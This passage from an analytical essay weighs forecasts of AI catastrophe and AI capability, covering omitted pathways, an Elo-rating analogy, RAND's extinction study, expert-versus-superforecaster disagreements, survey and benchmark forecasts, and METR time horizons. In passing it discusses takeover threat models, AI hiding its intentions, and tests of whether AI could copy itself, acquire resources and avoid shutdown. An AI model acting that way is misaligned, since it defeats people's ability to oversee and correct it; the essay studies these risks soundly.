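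Correcting for later collapses can change the estimate more than correcting for missing survival stories. If each apparent success leaves a 5% chance of a later collapse, the moderate optimist's estimate rises from 6.25% to 10.9%. Adding a 30% chance for other survival stories lowers it only to 9.2%.

#### Dangers add up, but safeguards can act on all of them

A single overlooked safeguard can offset many overlooked dangers. In the earlier example, the five listed pathways gave a total probability of 9.6%, and including eight unlisted ones raised it to 16.6%. If the forecaster also overlooked a safeguard that lowers the probability of every pathway by 40%, such as an effective international ban, the true total is 10.3%, close to the original estimate of 9.6%.

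People also tend to create safeguards in response to danger, so earlier forecasts will miss some of them. Carlsmith says that if he had been forecasting in 1950, he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further and be used more by 2021 than they were. He suggests that AI accidents could similarly lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. These responses require time and a survivable first accident, and he considers them less reliable if AI improves very quickly or hides its intentions.

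A defender of premise 5 must show that lists of AI dangers are incomplete and also argue that unlisted safeguards will be weak or late. History is only a partial guide, because a ban on a slow, visible technology may be easier to enforce than a ban on software.

### Predicting a loss without predicting the moves

Some people who expect an AI catastrophe reject the demand that they name a specific pathway to it, and they often use chess to explain why. An amateur who plays a world champion cannot predict which moves will lead to defeat, since anyone who could predict the champion's moves would play as well as the champion. But the amateur can still be almost certain of losing.

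Chess ratings make the prediction exact. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In chess, an Elo rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The formula doesn't use a list of openings or traps, so an incomplete list can't distort the estimate. This top-down estimate is reliable because the ratings come from many games between players of known strength.

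In the discussion of Soares's article, Rob Bensinger calls AI's progress in the board game Go a strong hint, though not proof, that human reasoning about science and engineering is as easy to surpass as human Go play. About a year passed between the first time an AI beat a human professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. AlphaGo Zero needed about 72 hours of play against itself to surpass what people had learned in 2,500 years.

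The argument is right that a forecaster can know the result without knowing the route, so an outcome isn't necessarily improbable just because nobody can describe how it would happen. But the argument can't provide a rating difference between AI and humanity, because they have never competed for control of the world. A commenter on Soares's article, titotal, complains that it assumes, without stating the premise, that an early rogue AI would win.

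The rating formula also assumes that both sides start with equal pieces, but people start with control of the factories, power stations and armies. A chess champion who starts without a queen can lose to a good amateur, although more capable AI might overcome people's advantage. Omitted pathways can also help the weaker side. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by a pathway that few people would have listed, exploiting a weakness that another computer program had found.

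Finally, the comparison assumes that the AI is playing against us. The usual reason for expecting this is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of this idea and concludes that none supports a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. If that is right, we would still need evidence about AI systems' goals to judge whether they would harm us, even if their abilities far exceeded ours.

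### Whether a catch-all can shelter a claim from evidence

The opposite complaint is that a claim about unspecified pathways may be impossible to test. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses a related worry, "regression to the inscrutable", in the interview *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*. People who worry about human extinction may end up focusing on the dangers that are hardest to examine, because closer examination has made the others look less serious.

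This could happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose people give every unfamiliar danger a 10% chance of being serious. Research then lowers that to 1% in nine cases out of ten and raises it to 91% in the tenth. The average is still 10%, as it should be. But most of the dangers that researchers have studied now stand at 1%, while all those they cannot study remain at 10%. A ranking will therefore put many unstudied dangers above studied ones, even if the two groups were equally dangerous to begin with.

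This pattern alone does not show that 10% is too high for the obscure dangers. A critic would also need a record of unfamiliar dangers in which far fewer than one in ten proved serious, and, as with any reference class, people would dispute which cases belong in it. The example does show that ranking near the top is no evidence that anyone has found a strong argument for a danger.

A forecaster can misuse a catch-all for unnamed pathways by keeping the total the same despite evidence against the named ones. Suppose a forecaster gives AI extinction a 10% probability, with 8% for named pathways and 2% for the rest, and none of them overlap. If research rules out every named pathway, the total should fall to 2/92, or 2.2%. A forecaster who still says 10% has raised the catch-all from 2.2% to 10% and needs a reason. Recording the split between named and unnamed pathways beforehand makes this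 change visible.

The total might need to fall further if the named pathways failed for a reason that applies widely, such as the difficulty of reaching everyone on Earth, because the unnamed pathways would then be less likely too. If each failed because of a technical detail specific to it, the 2% can stay roughly the same.

#### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through three specific pathways: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate. The study found that AI was unlikely at present to wipe out humanity on its own, but could do great damage if it had that aim, access to critical systems and the power to make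 decisions.

ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers thought extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and that pandemics were a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more real and tangible concerns than AI doom.

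Extinction is hard to cause because even a disease that killed all but one in 10,000 people would leave more than 800,000 alive. If the world's nuclear weapons cannot kill everyone, launching them would not cause extinction, whether an AI did so by hacking, by deceiving a general or by some method nobody has imagined. A study organised by physical means, such as disease or nuclear weapons, can therefore cover many ways of using each one that it doesn't list.

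The RAND report covers combinations of several means, and means that do not exist yet, less well. It is also about extinction, while Carlsmith's fifth step requires only that people permanently lose power, which an AI could bring about without killing most of them. RAND's findings therefore address a different question from Carlsmith's estimate.

### What would change each side's mind

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The project brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-range questions. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics'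 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%, so very different expectations about AI progress do not explain the gap. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only the last disagreement is directly about safeguards, but the sceptics could also be relying on unlisted obstacles in the other three.

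The sceptics and the concerned group also started from different defaults. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid extinction needs a special explanation. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, so they wanted a reason why humanity would fare better. A missing pathway therefore counts against catastrophe for the sceptics but against survival for the concerned group. Cappelen and colleagues present this reversal of the burden of proof as an advantage of survival stories. But the burden of proof is a rule for debates, and moving it does not make either outcome more likely.

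The participants looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates most. The sceptics mainly wanted evidence that a pathway to catastrophe had opened, such as lethal technologies being developed or AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, because they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group wanted to know whether progress in alignment research had opened a pathway to safety.

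One of the best shared questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the expected effect of learning the answer is to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, only about 5% of their disagreement. Later evidence could still test either position, but this leaves little to learn from before 2030.

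Six members of the concerned group lowered their risk estimates during the project, and three of them cited the greater attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release. This safeguard may or may not reduce the danger much, but it shows that a list of pathways to safety can grow within months.

The two groups' estimates were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population and very low wellbeing. If the sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 reflected a constant risk, it would grow to only about 1.6% in a thousand years. The rest of their 30% must come from the wider range of harms and from an expectation that the danger will rise. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future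 was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. So a sceptic can think that specific pathways to catastrophe this century are very unlikely and still expect many more to appear later.

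## AI capability forecasts made by parts and as a whole

Many forecasts of AI capabilities have passed their target dates and can be scored, unlike forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100, which can't be scored yet. One series of surveys also asked AI researchers about nearly the same milestone both as a whole and after they had thought about some of its parts.

### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts ran the surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey received responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes two questions given to different random subsets of the participants.

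The first question, which received 1,714 answers, was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, which received 774, was when machines could do the same for every occupation. Before answering the second question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. For both questions, respondents were told to consider only feasibility, not adoption.

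The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%. The 2016 figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put the 50% point 122 years away.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

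Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in all three surveys it was more than 60 years later.

People who had considered individual jobs expected full automation later, but this only appears to support the argument about lists, because the jobs in the survey are requirements for full automation rather than pathways to it. A single job that machines cannot do is enough to prevent full automation, so each job a respondent thinks about is a possible way for it not to happen. Support theory predicts that naming such jobs makes it seem more likely that machines will be unable to do some job, just as doctors gave a set of diagnoses a higher combined probability when the diagnoses were named.

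Missing pathways could still be part of the explanation. Someone thinking about surgeons can easily picture what makes surgery hard to automate, but not the technique that will eventually overcome the difficulty. Respondents may also have treated the occupations as too independent of one another. If 20 difficult occupations each have a 95% chance of being automatable by some date, the chance that all 20 will be is 36% if they are independent and 95% if they all depend on the same advance.

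Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and suggest several explanations unrelated to dividing a forecast into parts. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have answered the occupation question as if it asked about adoption, despite the instructions. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same definition and ask only half of them about particular jobs first.

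The survey also showed a framing effect that did not come from dividing the forecast into parts. Half the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is larger, at 24 years for tasks and 93 for occupations, but a forecast that can double when the question is asked differently is a poor standard for judging other forecasts.

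### What forecasters expected in 2022

Some forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can now be checked against actual events. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

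| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were far from independent. All of them depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures 1 in 500.

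The participants made the opposite error on green technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general tendency to overlook ways for technology to advance would not produce this pattern. The participants knew of ways to make hydrogen cheaply and overestimated how fast companies would adopt them.

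Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the median of all forecasts did not beat the trend rule. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

A newer panel made the same error about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the best system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems. The problems change each quarter, so later scores could be lower.

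Other groups have forecast more accurately. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey of forecasts for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. These forecasters expected fast progress, with a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. Their success suggests that the earlier errors came from particular assumptions about speed, and that forecasters could largely avoid those errors by updating the assumptions.

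### Reinforcement learning, underrated and then overrated

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers can do this on an enormous scale in mathematics and coding because a computer can check a proof or run a program. If the forecasters of 2022 had never considered this route, the olympiad result would be a good example of a missing pathway.

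The technique was well known. AlphaGo Zero had already used reinforcement learning to surpass human players at Go, where the rules decide who has won. But few people anticipated how much it would add to a large language model. As with the accident at Three Mile Island, a broad description of the pathway implies that people underrated it, while a narrow one implies that they missed it. A probability of 2.3% does not by itself show which happened.

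Results on the other benchmarks are clearer evidence that forecasters underrated a known method. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 86% of MMLU questions correctly in March 2023, 18 months before the company released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4 relied mainly on training a larger model on more text. Researchers already knew of this approach in 2022, so anyone surprised by the result had misjudged how well it would work.

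By early 2025 some forecasters expected too much progress rather than too little. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes arguments that greatly expanding reinforcement learning might let AI succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, by August 2025. Developers did expand it, and progress was faster than its historical rate, but there was no big jump. Forecasters had underrated reinforcement learning when they gave it little thought, then overrated it once it became the most discussed route to rapid progress. Premise 4, that no other error cancels the shortfall from missing pathways, is hard to defend if attention to a pathway can lead forecasters to overrate it.

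### Mathematics in 2026

AI models solved five of the six math olympiad problems in July 2025, and few mathematicians had expected this so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Many still doubted that the skill would extend to research. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* called AI useful as a research assistant but "still nowhere near" able to solve major open problems.

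On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

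In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers put the 50% date for solving a problem of this kind, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved after three years. That was a serious miss, though a median of 27 years still implies a 7% chance of success within three years if the yearly chance is constant. When asked to name a job likely to be among the last that machines would take over, respondents most often chose one in the "Computer and Mathematical" category.

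A base-rate forecast would have been even less accurate than the experts' forecasts. There were fewer than 32 resolutions in the 34 years to 2025, or less than one a year, so extending that rate would have predicted at most one in the following six months. The actual rate was about 70 times higher. The historical record covered the kinds of surprises human mathematicians produce, but a different process was now producing the proofs.

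Some of the new results used approaches that mathematicians had not listed. For decades, people tried to settle a question about which equations have solutions in fractions by looking for a formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. Nobody found one, and the AI's proof doesn't need one. OpenAI's model also proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Frank Calegari called a result "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the full hypothesis. Anyone estimating the chance of either result from the known approaches would have left out the one that worked.

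The methods were often familiar. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the weaker form describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick, and two papers that used it, in the AI's solutions to two very different problems. A list of known parts can miss their combinations, as with the pairs of AI risks.

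The successes also went beyond results one might expect from fast searching. A counterexample disproves a general claim with a single case, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many. Counterexamples make up 21% of the problems in OpenAI's release. djbinder finds a similar share among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

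### METR's trend in task length

Forecasters can avoid listing routes by following a measure of overall ability. The best known is the time horizon of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months (*METR time horizons now 10x year*). A revision in January 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*).

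The trend sped up, so people who extended it also forecast too little progress. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 11, while doubling every 131 days multiplies it by 48. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a similar acceleration in its own index to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The trend had no separate term for this new route, but the route changed its slope, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier data points.

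Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast from inside METR. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and forecast 24 hours. By February a new model had reached about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

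METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

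#### When the sources of a trend change

An overall trend can continue while its sources change, as it did for transistor density. If computing power for training grows fourfold each year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, the combined gain is twelvefold a year. If growth in computing power then drops to twofold and algorithmic gains rise to sixfold, the total is still twelvefold. Someone who followed only computing power would wrongly expect a marked slowdown.

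Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outside estimates have typically been too high. Forecasters who derived capabilities from those estimates therefore typically overestimated training compute, and they had to guess at algorithmic progress, which mattered more.

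However, when one source of growth runs out, another may not replace it. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power. If total computing power grows fourfold a year while the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% over two years, the computing power spent on reinforcement learning grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that the share can at most double, so growth must soon fall back to fourfold a year unless another source of growth replaces the rising share.

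Like a list, a trend can omit a pathway. This happens when the measured quantity does not reflect that pathway. Kaplan's article presents a curve of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning comes later and does not affect this measure, so a forecaster who extended the curve would leave out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

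#### What a straight line measures

The time horizon is also an uneven measure of capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AI improved at a steady rate, its time horizon would grow faster between 2 and 30 minutes and slow down afterwards. This could explain part of the acceleration in METR's plot, but it could hardly explain the acceleration in Epoch AI's other measures.

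Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so a straight line on one scale may be a curve on another. Forecasters can still predict the score itself, but they run into difficulty when they use it to stand for something else, such as the power to transform the economy.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Driverless cars are the standard example of AI that arrived later than its builders expected. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service by 2021, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that such cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022, and human drivers still provide most Lyft rides. The forecasters were right that the technology could work, since driverless taxis now operate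 in several American cities.

Driving and mathematics differ in how many attempts must succeed. OpenAI's model failed on more than 90% of the problems it tried, but the failures mattered little because one correct proof is enough (an OR gate). A car has to handle nearly everything it meets (an AND gate). If a journey contains 1,000 situations and the car handles each correctly 99.9% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of completing the journey without an error. The items a forecaster leaves out are therefore more likely to be routes to success in mathematics and obstacles in driving.

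Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one observed at Google. If real work followed the same trend with a delay, doubling every 131 days, it would reach the current extrapolated horizon in a little under two years. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which suggests that real work contains difficulties that the tests leave out.

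In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. A hospital that could use a better diagnostic system may first have to retrain staff, change its records and settle who is liable for mistakes. A forecaster who lists only technical milestones omits these steps. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which METR's latest results seem to support. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it must lead to superintelligence.

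Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because mathematics advanced so fast. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, puts the median date for full automation at 2040. In a debate that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would set off an intelligence explosion and surpass every human expert before 2029.

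Both of them know about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they disagree about reference classes, specifically how far mathematics is a guide to other work. AI research is partly checkable. A developer can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was the right one to study. Patel's forecast depends on the checkable part being large enough, or on AI learning the rest in some other way.

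### From two years ahead to seventy

The AI results show that many experts underestimated progress over two to four years. Most of these errors concerned speed, and expecting a milestone sooner often adds little to the estimated probability of reaching it by a distant date. The errors therefore do not show that experts underestimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 even more. In the 2023 project that brought sceptics and concerned experts together, both groups already gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in most economically important domains by 2100. If catastrophe requires such AI and the risk it brings stays the same, raising that 90% to 100% would raise a 1% estimate of catastrophe only to 1.1%.

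If powerful AI arrives earlier, there is more time for something to go wrong. At a constant risk of 0.2% a year after it arrives, the risk by 2100 is 9.5% if it arrives in 2050 and 13.1% if it arrives in 2030. An earlier arrival also leaves less time to prepare, which could raise the yearly risk. None of the benchmark results measure this yearly risk.

Good short-range forecasters also disagree about the long range. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk. Among people who forecast 2025 AI progress, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about whether such scores will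 lead to automated research.

These misses also don't test premise 2, that lists cover less of an outcome as the horizon lengthens. A test would need forecasts made by the same method for several horizons, with a record of which routes each forecaster had considered. The tournament's resolved questions cover only the first three years, and its next group resolves in 2030. One of these is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Even those forecasts were made only eight years ahead, about a tenth of the distance from 2022 to 2100.
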